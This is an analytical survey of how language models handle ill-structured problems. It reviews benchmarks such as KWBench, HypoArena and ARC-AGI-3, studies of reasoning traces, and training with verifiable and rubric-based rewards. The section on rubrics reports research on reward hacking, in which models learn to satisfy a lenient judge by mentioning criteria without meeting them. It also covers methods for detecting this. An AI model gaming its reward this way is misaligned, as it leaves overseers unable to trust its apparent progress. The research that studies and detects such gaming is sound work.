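An order to send the trucks to "the forward base" is incomplete if there are two forward bases. The planner could guess, but a single question would settle which one is meant. A question can also help when conditions contradict each other, but it has to be about which condition to relax. The planner might ask whether the convoy may arrive half an hour late or leave part of its load behind.

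Questions take time, so asking about everything is also a mistake. If a question is certain to resolve the doubt, it is worth asking when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the solver's best guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the planner has the wrong base in mind, and that going there would waste six hours. The expected loss is 36 minutes, so a radio call that takes five minutes is well worth it. If the doubt is about where to park, with a 10 per cent chance of wasting ten minutes, the expected loss is one minute and the planner should just choose a spot. The cost of asking can also rise sharply, for example if a radio call would reveal the convoy's position.

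Needless questions can easily outnumber useful ones, because most requests are complete enough to act on. If 10 requests in 100 lack something essential, and a model asks a question on 90 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others, it will ask 9 useful questions and 18 needless ones. If each question takes five minutes to answer, users will spend an hour and a half on the needless ones. On a benchmark made up only of incomplete requests, this model would score 90 per cent and a model that always asked a question would score 100, because such a benchmark doesn't measure needless questions.

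Choosing the right question to ask is a separate skill from solving the problem. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact and had them choose from a list the question that would make the problem solvable. The leading models of early 2025 did very well on school mathematics but chose correctly only about 40 to 50 per cent of the time on logic and planning problems. Models often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when nothing was missing. Real requests are harder in one respect, because nobody supplies a list of possible questions.

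Laban and colleagues found a related weakness when they split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns of a conversation. Models tended to make assumptions early, attempt a full answer too soon and then rely too much on that answer, even though they only had to wait or ask for the missing information. The experiment shows that guessing harms later answers as well as the first, but it doesn't establish how much a well-timed question would have helped.

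A convincing test of clarifying questions would need complete and incomplete versions of the same request, and a penalty for each question the model asks. A model could then lose marks for asking too many questions or too few. The right penalty depends on the setting, because an office assistant interrupting its user does less harm than a planning system interrupting a commander during a battle.

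### Finding the problem in an ordinary request

Sometimes a request looks complete but leaves out the real difficulty. A manager asks for a performance improvement plan, a document that sets goals an employee must meet to keep the job. The employee is a senior engineer who is technically strong but has driven three colleagues to resign. The accompanying papers show that he once sued a former employer for wrongful termination and that he is the only person who understands three critical systems. An experienced manager would realise that the plan may end up as evidence in court, and that the company needs his knowledge in writing before he leaves.

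This is one of 223 tasks in *KWBench*, a benchmark by Maloo (2026). Most come from real professional incidents in fields such as acquisitions, contract negotiation, clinical pharmacy and fraud analysis. The model receives the raw material and a request for a finished piece of work, with no hint about what kind of problem it is. It can run code on every task, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain a failure.

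Each task has fifteen criteria, and a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, decides separately whether the answer meets each one. Five of them are mandatory. For the engineer's plan, they include goals that he can meet without colleagues' cooperation, objective measures of success, a goal for documenting his systems, and no reliance on feedback from colleagues, since he could call it a conspiracy. An answer that misses any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise

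score = 0.40 + 0.35 × g + 0.25 × i

where g is the share of the five "good-to-have" criteria that the answer meets and i is the share of the five "ideal" ones. An answer that meets all the mandatory criteria, four of the good-to-have ones and three of the ideal ones scores 0.83. If it then fails one mandatory criterion, it scores 0.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 16 models, passing all the mandatory criteria on 61 of 219 tasks, or 27.9 per cent. GPT-5.4 followed with 21.1 per cent. These figures come from each model's best run out of three. On 107 of the 223 tasks, no model passed, and every leading model scored zero on the engineer's plan. On the tasks they passed, the top two models averaged 83 and 84 per cent.

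Maloo calls the typical error the cooperative default, meaning that models accept the request and the facts as stated, as if nobody involved had a motive to mislead. In one task, a company that pays for finding software bugs sees the number found rise by 316 per cent. The models congratulated the company, and none pointed out that the developer who had written the code found 67 per cent of the bugs. In another, a sales executive's bonus depends on exceeding his target, which he does by 14 per cent every quarter. He presents 50 pages of gloomy market analysis to argue for a low target. Every model negotiated mildly over the number, and none asked why he had turned pessimistic.

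These failures are hard to catch because much of the work is good. On tasks where Opus scored zero, it still met about 60 per cent of the good-to-have criteria. A reader would see accurate figures, a sensible layout and a professional tone, and might not notice that the answer addressed the wrong problem.

The 27.9 per cent pass rate is easy to misread, however, because a model must meet all five mandatory criteria to pass a task. A model that met each criterion 77 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 27 per cent of tasks (0.77⁵). The pass rate is therefore compatible with a model that usually notices most of what matters. All-or-nothing scoring makes sense for a legal document that one bad clause can ruin, but it doesn't measure how often the model recognises the problem at all.

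Maloo reports that models explain the relevant ideas correctly when asked directly, and concludes that they fail to apply what they know. That is plausible, but the study lacks the decisive comparison, which would give the same models the same tasks with a hint, such as a warning that the executive's bonus depends on the target. If the hint restored the scores, the models' difficulty would be in recognising the problem; otherwise, they may be unable to work out the right response. Maloo acknowledges this gap, along with the reliance on a single judge and the lack of a human baseline.

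The benchmark's view of what the real problem is is also open to question. In one of the acquisition tasks, the buyer sets a 48-hour deadline, and the expected reading is that the buyer privately values the company at more than the offer. That may be right, but the buyer's financing could also be about to expire. Because the obvious reading is wrong in every scenario, the benchmark doesn't penalise a model for seeing a scheme behind every deadline, although baseless suspicion can ruin a good deal in a real office.

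### Forming hypotheses from fragments

An investigator often knows that something is wrong before anyone knows what it is. If a company's servers start returning errors and the logs are incomplete, an engineer might suspect a memory leak, or two services each waiting for the other. In a useful list of possible causes, each one fits the known facts, is distinct from the others and comes with a way to check it. Listing possible causes is the first stage of abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best available explanation from incomplete evidence.

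In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 such cases. They started from finished documents, including scientific papers, company reports, engineers' accounts of system failures and official accident investigations. A language model, GPT-5.4, removed the conclusions and kept the facts, and a second process checked that the remaining text did not reveal the answer. Experts reviewed 60 of the cases and approved 92 per cent on every criterion. The model under test receives only the remaining facts and is asked to propose hypotheses, each with supporting evidence or a plan for testing it. This instruction makes the task more explicit than those in KWBench.

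Several sets of hypotheses may be good, so Zhong and colleagues did not grade answers against a key. A model judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared two answers to the same case at a time. It considered how well they fitted the facts and how well they supported their claims, and where a case called for several hypotheses, also how broad, distinct and useful the set was. It judged every pair twice with the order swapped, because model judges can favour whichever answer comes first. A statistical model then turned the results into ratings. In its standard form, it gives each competitor a strength and estimates the chance that A beats B as

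P(A beats B) = a / (a + b + θ√(ab))

where a and b are the two strengths and θ sets how common ties are. If A is four times as strong as B and θ is 1, A wins 57 per cent of the time, B wins 14 per cent and the rest are ties.

The ratings start from 1,500. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were rated highest, at 1,654, 1,653 and 1,631. A reference set of hypotheses, which GPT-5.4 had extracted from the original documents and Zhong and colleagues had entered anonymously, came fourth with 1,591. The weakest model, Kimi K2.5, had 1,290.

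This evidence doesn't show that the best models now form better hypotheses than experts. The reference is a language model's summary of what the experts wrote, and experts writing a final report have little reason to list the ideas they abandoned. The result also depends on the scoring method. When the same judge graded each answer separately from 1 to 5, the reference came first with 4.85, ahead of 4.73 for the best models. Nearly all answers scored above 4 in this format, which leaves little room to tell them apart, but the change in ranking is still awkward.

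The judge's ranking of the models was close to the human experts' ranking overall, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90. Tau ranged from 0.97 in finance to 0.53 in biomedical science, where the judge and the experts would order only about three in four pairs of models the same way.

The typical errors were subtler than factual mistakes. Weaker models offered only a few familiar explanations when the facts supported many, or merged several causes into one hypothesis too vague to test. Some models produced a rich analysis but left most of its ideas out of the final answer, especially when they followed formal methods from intelligence analysis, such as laying out competing hypotheses and checking the evidence against each. Access to these methods raised the rating of Kimi K2.5, a weaker model, by 88 points but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger one, by nearly 60.

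The most important limit is that the scoring criteria omit correctness. A list of elegant, distinct and testable hypotheses can win a comparison even if it omits the actual cause of the accident. For the server failure, an engineer would happily accept a clumsier list that included the real fault. Since the source documents usually contain a conclusion, Zhong and colleagues could also report how often each model's list includes the cause that investigators eventually found. This would give the ratings a check outside the judge's opinion, though it wouldn't replace their method, because investigators are sometimes wrong and a good hypothesis can turn out false.

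### Games that withhold their rules and goal

Progress has been much faster on a different kind of unstated problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of simple computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to work out the rules by experimenting, guess the goal and then reach it, over a series of levels that combine earlier lessons in new ways. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

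The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each completed level, the basic formula is

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

where the human figure comes from a typical successful tester. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25 per cent, and if it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and there is a cap on the reward for beating the human figure. A low score can therefore mean that the model solved levels wastefully as well as that it failed to solve them. The claim that humans can solve all of the games also needs care. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed, so it is not true that every person could solve every game.

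When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, and the standard one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a compact notation to track them.

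Some of the earlier failure was therefore a failure of memory. A player who keeps forgetting what a key does will struggle to work out a game's goal, even if each move is clever. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's harness and its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum effort.

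But memory doesn't explain the whole improvement. With the same standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and the newer Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The March result is now out of date as proof that AI systems cannot work out unstated rules and goals.

### Discovering a goal and choosing one

This success is limited evidence of how well models handle ill-structured problems, because finding a hidden goal is only partly the same ability as choosing a reasonable one. The two differ in what happens after a wrong guess. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the goal is a condition that a programmer has written into the code. A player who believes the goal is to collect the blue squares can collect them and see whether the level ends. The prompt also specifies that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, which implies that there is a definite condition to find. The game starts out ill-structured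 for the player, but the player can repeatedly test guesses against that condition.

Some missing goals in ordinary work are like this, such as the commander's unstated reason for wanting the delay at the river. The staff would also like to discover the enemy's goal. The skills that ARC-AGI-3 rewards, such as exploring, keeping several explanations in mind and giving up a bad one, should help with both. They will help less than in a game, because the planner gets few chances to experiment and the enemy may try to mislead.

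Other goals have to be decided rather than discovered. No experiment would show whether keeping the hospital's bridge is worth an extra hour of delay. A sensible adviser can work out the consequences of each option, explain which values favour each one, and leave the decision to whoever is responsible for it. A system that treated the question as another hidden rule might instead predict the commander's preference and act on that prediction as if it were an order.

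The published scores are weak evidence that the abilities are distinct. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and passed 27.9 per cent of KWBench's tasks, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent and passed 21.1 per cent. Both models could sometimes find the unstated problem in an office memo but made almost no progress in an unfamiliar game. The comparison is rough because the scoring rules differ greatly and the office tasks draw on knowledge that the games exclude. Even so, a large gain on the games is not enough to infer a similar gain on the memos. It would be more informative to run GPT-6 Astra on KWBench, with and without hints, and to include some tasks in which the obvious reading is correct.

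## How reasoning changes as structure falls away, and what training has to do with it

Scores on KWBench and ARC-AGI-3 record whether a model found the problem or the goal, but not how it searched. Reasoning traces partly show that process. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares 192,212 traces from 18 models with 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. It finds that models show nearly all the elements of human reasoning but differ in meta-reasoning, which means monitoring and steering one's own reasoning by setting goals, checking progress and noticing what one doesn't know. It also suggests that training with verifiable rewards may partly explain this difference.

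### Coding the traces

Most of the traces come from 16 text models that each attempted 10,597 problems. Only 539 of these are ill-structured, and they belong to three of Jonassen's types: case analysis, design and dilemmas. For the comparison with people, the researchers wrote 30 new problems that need no special knowledge. Ten are well-structured story problems, ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are ill-structured case analyses. In one of the diagnosis problems, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person, and the solver has to explain what is happening and suggest what to do about it. Online volunteers talked through some of the new problems, and 15 of the models answered all 30 once.

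Li and colleagues looked for 28 elements of reasoning, which they sorted into four groups:

- properties that sound reasoning keeps throughout, such as logical coherence;
- meta-cognitive controls, which are self-awareness, awareness of the context, choice of strategy, goal management and evaluation;
- ways of organising knowledge, for example by cause or by time;
- operations, such as selective attention (picking out the details that matter), forward chaining (working step by step from known facts towards the goal) and verification.

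Verification checks a single step, while evaluation judges whether the whole approach is working. For example, the planner at the river verifies that the engineers can reach the bridge by 17:00, and evaluates whether holding the bridge is still a good idea.

GPT-4.1 read every trace, marked the passages where each element appears, and scored the element as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2). The researchers developed its instructions with the help of two people who had scored a set of pilot traces, but they report no figure for how closely the final coding matches human judgment. Because longer traces contain more elements, they also adjusted each score for length:

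adjusted score = score × log(368) / log(number of words)

Here 368 is the median trace length in words. A score of 2 stays at 2 in a trace of that length and falls to 1.71 in a trace of 1,000 words.

To find out which elements go with good answers, they used a measure called positive pointwise mutual information, or PPMI. It starts from

PMI = log [ P(element and success) / (P(element) × P(success)) ]

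and replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose that 50 of 100 traces reach a good answer and 40 show selective attention. If the two were unrelated, about 20 traces would have both. If 30 do, the ratio is 1.5 and the PPMI is 0.41 with natural logarithms. If 20 or fewer do, it is zero.

Averaged over the elements, PPMI was 0.091 on well-structured problems, 0.298 on intermediate ones and 0.217 on ill-structured ones. Li and colleagues infer that using the right elements matters more when no fixed procedure exists. They may be right, but their measure can't separate an element's effect from the quality of the model that used it, because they computed it for each type of problem rather than for each model. The weakest models use fewer elements and fail far more often on open problems. Accuracy ranged from 30.5 to 81.3 per cent on algorithmic problems and from 4.7 to 91.9 per cent on case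 analyses. A strong model that uses many elements would therefore raise PPMI on case analyses even if none of them helped it.

### What changes on open problems

On the 30 shared problems, human traces contained 41 per cent fewer elements when the problem was ill-structured than when it was well-structured, and model traces contained 26 per cent fewer. This count appears to cover only elements that GPT-4.1 marked as clearly present. With partial credit included, the changes that the paper lists for each element add up to a rise in total score of about 4.6 points for people and 3.2 for models. Reasoning on ill-structured problems seems to contain fewer clear examples of each element and more faint ones, so whether it has fewer elements overall depends heavily on how clear an example must be to count.

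The changes in individual elements are more informative. The table shows how the adjusted scores for the five meta-cognitive controls and verification change from story problems to case analyses.

| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Context awareness | +0.66 | +0.79 |
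| Strategy selection | +0.52 | +0.67 |

When the problem was open, people kept track of their goals and limits slightly more, while models did so less. Models also cut back sharply on checking, which people did almost as much as before. But models increased their attention to context and their discussion of strategies even more than people did, so their meta-reasoning as a whole did not collapse. In all six rows, the difference between the groups is larger than chance would readily explain.

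The table also doesn't show the starting levels. Over all 30 problems, model traces scored higher than human ones on goal management (1.21 against 0.79), evaluation (0.94 against 0.61) and verification (0.67 against 0.41). The models' scores therefore had more room to drop, and the finding is more about the direction of change than the amount of checking. Part of the drop in verification may also come from defining it as checking against criteria fixed in advance, since a case analysis has few such criteria. This can't fully explain the drop, because the same definition applied to people.

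Li and colleagues also report that models most often begin to build a solution before they represent the problem, but the evidence for this is weakest on the open problems where rushing would do the most harm. Forward chaining was the most common first element in traces on algorithmic problems (36 per cent) and diagnosis problems (45 per cent), but neither type is ill-structured. On story problems, the successful pattern began with forward chaining for both people and models. On the ten case analyses, the typical model trace had no forward chaining among its seven main elements and picked out the relevant details early, much as the typical human trace did.

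### Coherent traces and "accurate" answers

Logical coherence separates correct from incorrect reasoning less clearly in models than in people. It averaged 1.81 in people's correct traces and 1.02 in their incorrect ones, so a listener could often tell that something had gone wrong. In models, it averaged 1.94 in correct traces and about 1.77 in incorrect ones. Anyone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning, such as a staff officer reviewing a plan, would therefore get little warning of a mistake from the argument's coherence. Missing checks are a better sign, since verification averaged 0.79 in the models' correct traces and 0.21 in their incorrect ones, although the mix of easy and hard problems may account for some of that difference.

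None of this shows what happened inside the model. A model can write "let me check" without checking anything, and it may check something without writing it down. One test is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues propose doing this for individual elements, such as by reversing the result of a verification step. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on the check. Until somebody runs such tests, the coding describes how models write about open problems, and we are still partly guessing at how they solve them.

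Accuracy is also a loose measure here. Where a problem had a known answer, GPT-4.1 compared the response with it. Where it had none, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a reference response, and an answer counted as correct if GPT-4.1 rated it at least as good. A high score on a dilemma therefore means only that one model rated the answer well against Claude's. The 16 models averaged 69.8 per cent on dilemmas and 61.7 per cent on algorithmic problems, but these scores don't show that dilemmas are easier for models than routine calculations.

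GPT-4.1 judged only about 38 per cent of people's answers correct by the same standard, while the averages in the paper imply a figure of about 80 per cent for the models. This doesn't prove that the models reasoned better, because a rambling spoken answer is at a disadvantage when compared with a polished reference. But the study can't be used to argue that human meta-reasoning led to better answers. Meta-cognitive controls made up 25 per cent of the reasoning in incorrect human traces and only 17 per cent in correct ones, mainly because people who were struggling said so. Human self-awareness may therefore be more useful for warning others that an answer could be wrong than for finding the right one.

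### Guiding a model through a dilemma

Li and colleagues then tested whether models would do better if somebody told them how successful reasoning usually proceeds. The experiment had four steps:

1. For each of 11 problem types, the researchers extracted a chain of seven elements associated with good answers, along with the order in which they occur.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each chain into written instructions.
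3. Fifteen open models received these instructions in front of the problem. For each type, the researchers sampled 50 problems per model, half of which the model had originally answered correctly and half incorrectly.
4. GPT-4.1 graded the answers with and without the instructions against the same references.

For a dilemma, the instructions are to identify the values and interests in conflict, generate possible resolutions, decide how to choose between them, and then examine the decisive details while checking that the whole argument is consistent. In the case of the hospital's bridge, the model would start with the conflict between an extra hour of delay and the patients' access to care. It might then consider blocking the bridge with vehicles instead of destroying it, and work out what each option would mean for the patients, the enemy and the friendly troops who need the bridge next week.

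The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for models grouped by their accuracy without guidance.

| Models | All types | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |

The weakest models lost accuracy overall, perhaps because following a long plan while solving a problem was too much for them. They also varied a great deal, with one gaining 21.3 points on ill-structured problems and another losing 15.3. Among the strongest models, the gain came mostly from dilemmas and case analyses. Their accuracy on design problems, the type closest to drawing up a plan, rose by only 2.0 points, less than the standard error of 2.6.

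The 18.8-point gain also depends on how the researchers chose the problems, because a sample that includes many earlier failures leaves more room for improvement. On the full set of dilemmas, the strongest five models already averaged 89 per cent without help, so they could have gained at most 11 points. Sampling earlier failures is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it exaggerates the improvement an ordinary user would notice.

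It is also unclear which part of the guidance helped. The paper reports no comparison with other instructions of similar length, such as the same elements in a random order or a plain reminder to consider both sides. And since Claude wrote both the guidance and the reference answers to open problems, the guidance may have led models towards answers that resemble Claude's. The experiment is still encouraging because it suggests that capable models can do better on some open problems without further training. But somebody has to know the type of problem in advance, which is difficult when a problem mixes types, as the river order does. The study also left out strategic performance because testing it requires repeated interaction with an environment.

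### Are verifiable rewards the cause?

If models check themselves less when a problem has no checkable answer, their training is an obvious suspect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, explains the appeal of verifiable rewards. Often nobody can easily demonstrate the right path to an answer, but a program can check where a path ended. So the model tries its own paths, and training makes those that end in correct answers more likely. To explain the gap on ill-structured problems, four things have to be true:

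1. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers.
2. This training teaches models to check their work, because a check that catches an error earns a reward.
3. The habits it teaches do not carry over to problems without checkable answers.
4. The lack of those habits makes answers to such problems worse.

Training with verifiable rewards uses mostly mathematics and code. Companies often combine this training with rewards based on human preferences, but the mixture used for the strongest closed models is not public.

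Such training plausibly teaches checking, but Li and colleagues did not test this. They compared finished models, and six of their 16 text models were smaller ones that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, not by earning the rewards themselves. A better test would be to code traces from one model at successive stages of training and find when its checking on easy problems begins to diverge from its checking on open ones. Li and colleagues suggest studying training stages this way but leave it to future work.

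*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the benefits carry over. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems each, using the same training method and varying only the source of the problems and the reward. One reward came from a verifier that compared the final answer with a known one. The other came from a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences that scores a whole response without seeing a reference answer. MATH-500 measures mathematical accuracy, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a model judge prefers the answers to those of another model.

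| Training problems | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Several subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Several subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier clearly improved open-ended answers, producing 45 per cent of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 71 per cent on Arena-Hard. Training on more checkable problems did not close the gap with chat training. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable problems from many subjects, scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on the two benchmarks.

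The training problems account for more of the shortfall than the verifier does. On mathematics problems, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Keeping the reward model and moving from mathematics to chat requests added another 26.9. Answers to a mathematics problem differ in little besides correctness, so a model learns little more from them even when the reward covers the whole response. In practice the two causes are hard to separate, because most chat requests have no answer that a verifier can check.

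Li and colleagues raise a related worry, citing research that found reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model produces. That would matter for an order like the one at the river, where a staff needs several different courses of action. Yin and colleagues found no sign of this narrowing in mathematics. On a competition exam, their trained models were more likely than the untrained one to get at least one answer right, at every number of tries up to 32 per problem. But a wider range of correct answers to an exam is only distantly related to a wider range of plans.

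These results come from small models, and the open-ended tests are ordinary user requests, which are seldom ill-structured in the way a campaign plan is. Both the reward model and the tests also favour answers that people tend to like in a chat. Chat training still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard when the scoring discounted length and formatting, so style doesn't fully explain its advantage. But the experiment didn't measure goal management or self-checking.

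The last step in this explanation, from missing habits to worse answers, is supported mainly by the guidance experiment and by associations within traces. Training is therefore a reasonable partial explanation. A model trained only on well-structured problems will probably improve less on open ones than a model trained on both. No study has yet directly tested the stronger claim that verifiable rewards cause models to stop monitoring themselves on ill-structured problems.

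### Rewards from rubrics

The natural remedy is to train models on open problems too, but this requires a reward. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes that some earlier attempts to extend verifiable rewards used answers of only about ten words. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open tasks into multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. This gives a model practice in telling a good plan from a bad one, but not in thinking of the farmer's tractors, because the options are supplied.

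Rubrics allow longer and freer answers. A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

A rubric for the river might give a weight of 3 to keeping the bridge open until the friendly unit has crossed, 2 to watching the fords and 1 to keeping a reserve. A plan that does everything except keep a reserve would score 5/6, or 0.83. A careless judge might give a 1 to a plan that only mentions all three, and training on that score would teach the model to mention the items without planning for them.

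Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of reward hacking in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) awarding the points. A panel of three much stronger models also graded the answers, but their grades did not affect training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated what share all three panel models rejected.

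With the weak judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science, so by the end most of what the model seemed to learn was improvement only in the judge's opinion. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

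The judges made three kinds of error about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer never made, and accepted a passage on the right topic that lacked the specific point required. For the river plan, for example, a judge might see the word "fords" and give credit for watching them.

A rubric may also omit something important, which a better judge does not fix. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that rated overall quality without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics probably encouraged this, because every criterion had a positive weight, so adding a claim could earn points but never lose them, even if the claim was false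 or useless.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model can't keep tailoring its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them.

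Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning signal that doesn't require an outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less probable the same answers are when the rubric is hidden. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. Within each training run, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores. With the weak judges, it stopped improving at about the same time as real quality did.

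These methods can make a model follow a rubric more faithfully, but somebody still has to decide what belongs in it. For the delay at the river, experienced officers could probably agree on many criteria. Council members who disagree about what makes a budget fair would write different rubrics, and a model trained on one rubric would learn that side's answer.

### Translating a vague problem for a solver

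Another remedy leaves training alone and divides the work. A language model turns the vague description into a formal problem, and an ordinary program solves that. VCSearch did this for defective mathematics problems. Huntsman (2025), in *Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity*, applies the idea to claims that may conflict. The language model gives each related pair of statements a weight from −1 (inconsistent) to +1 (consistent), and the program then divides the statements into two groups, one to accept and one to reject, so as to maximise

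coherence = −(sum of the weights between the two groups)

The statements "X is hot" and "X is bright" fit together, with a weight of +1, and each conflicts with "X is cold and dark", with a weight of −1. Separating "cold and dark" from the other two gives a coherence of 2, while separating "bright" from the other two gives 0, so the program keeps "hot" and "bright" together. It can't determine which group is true, so somebody has to set it to favour, for example, direct observations over rumours.

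Huntsman also tries a small household puzzle. Bob refuses to fix things when Alice asks and complains about it, and Dave behaves very much like Bob. The question is whether Dave will fix the WiFi if Charlie asks. The model o1-mini assigned weights to the statements 15 times, and the program used the median weights. The program rejected the claims that Dave would do the job and that he would not complain, as most people would expect.

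In a longer version, Huntsman changed one belief, so that Dave now likes solving technical problems. Three divisions then tied for best. In one, every claim was accepted, including both that Dave would fix the WiFi and that he wouldn't. In another, only the claim that he wouldn't was rejected, and in the third, the claim that he would complain was rejected as well. Averaging the three gives an 83 per cent chance that Dave does the job. The tie is a reasonable response to conflicting evidence, and a program that reports it is more useful than a model that confidently picks one story. But the 83 per cent comes from counting tied solutions, not from how often people like Dave fix things.

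These are worked examples, so they don't establish how often the method succeeds on vague problems. The last step is exact and anyone can inspect the weights, but the solver doesn't check the translation. If the model misjudges a weight, the program will find the best answer to the wrong problem. If nobody wrote down that the hospital depends on the bridge, the plan will leave the hospital out, however long the solver runs.

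## Messy software work and open-ended research

People seldom write down everything that matters before they assign a task. If models depend on complete instructions, they should do worse in ordinary jobs than on benchmarks. Software is a good place to check this, because automated tests can measure some qualities of code but not others, and researchers have several years of results to compare. In some of these studies, unlike in KWBench, the people who normally review such work judged the models' work.

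### Rating how messy a task is

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for this gap in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave AI agents about 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled people on most of them. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act, look at the result and act again. For each model they estimated a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The formula is equivalent to

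chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the formula predicts success on 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 33 per cent of two-hour tasks.

Two contractors and a researcher then checked all but the shortest tasks for 16 "messiness" factors, marking each as present or absent. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. Some factors describe missing structure, such as scoring rules that the agent cannot fully know, no way to check an answer during the work, and unstated requirements that a useful result must meet. Others, such as limited resources or a changing environment, make a task harder without affecting its goal. The score therefore mixes lack of structure with other kinds of difficulty.

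Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted. Among tasks of the same length, each extra messiness point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. The true effect may be smaller, because Kwa and colleagues chose messiness factors they expected to trouble the models of the time.

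Transcripts of failed attempts suggest some causes. Agents often could not tell whether a solution was right when they had no tests to run. They also tended to assume they already knew what they needed. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that explained how to use an interface, but agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error.

A small experiment with file names suggests that not every kind of messiness makes a task harder for a model. In the original task, the agent had to find "the AR report" among many files and answer a question about it. In a messier version, the file and folder names were meaningless and the question no longer named the report. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of the model o1 rose from 34 to 50 per cent. In the original version, the report was actually called the "ARA report", so o1 often searched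 for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. In the messier version, it had no name to search for, so it looked more widely.

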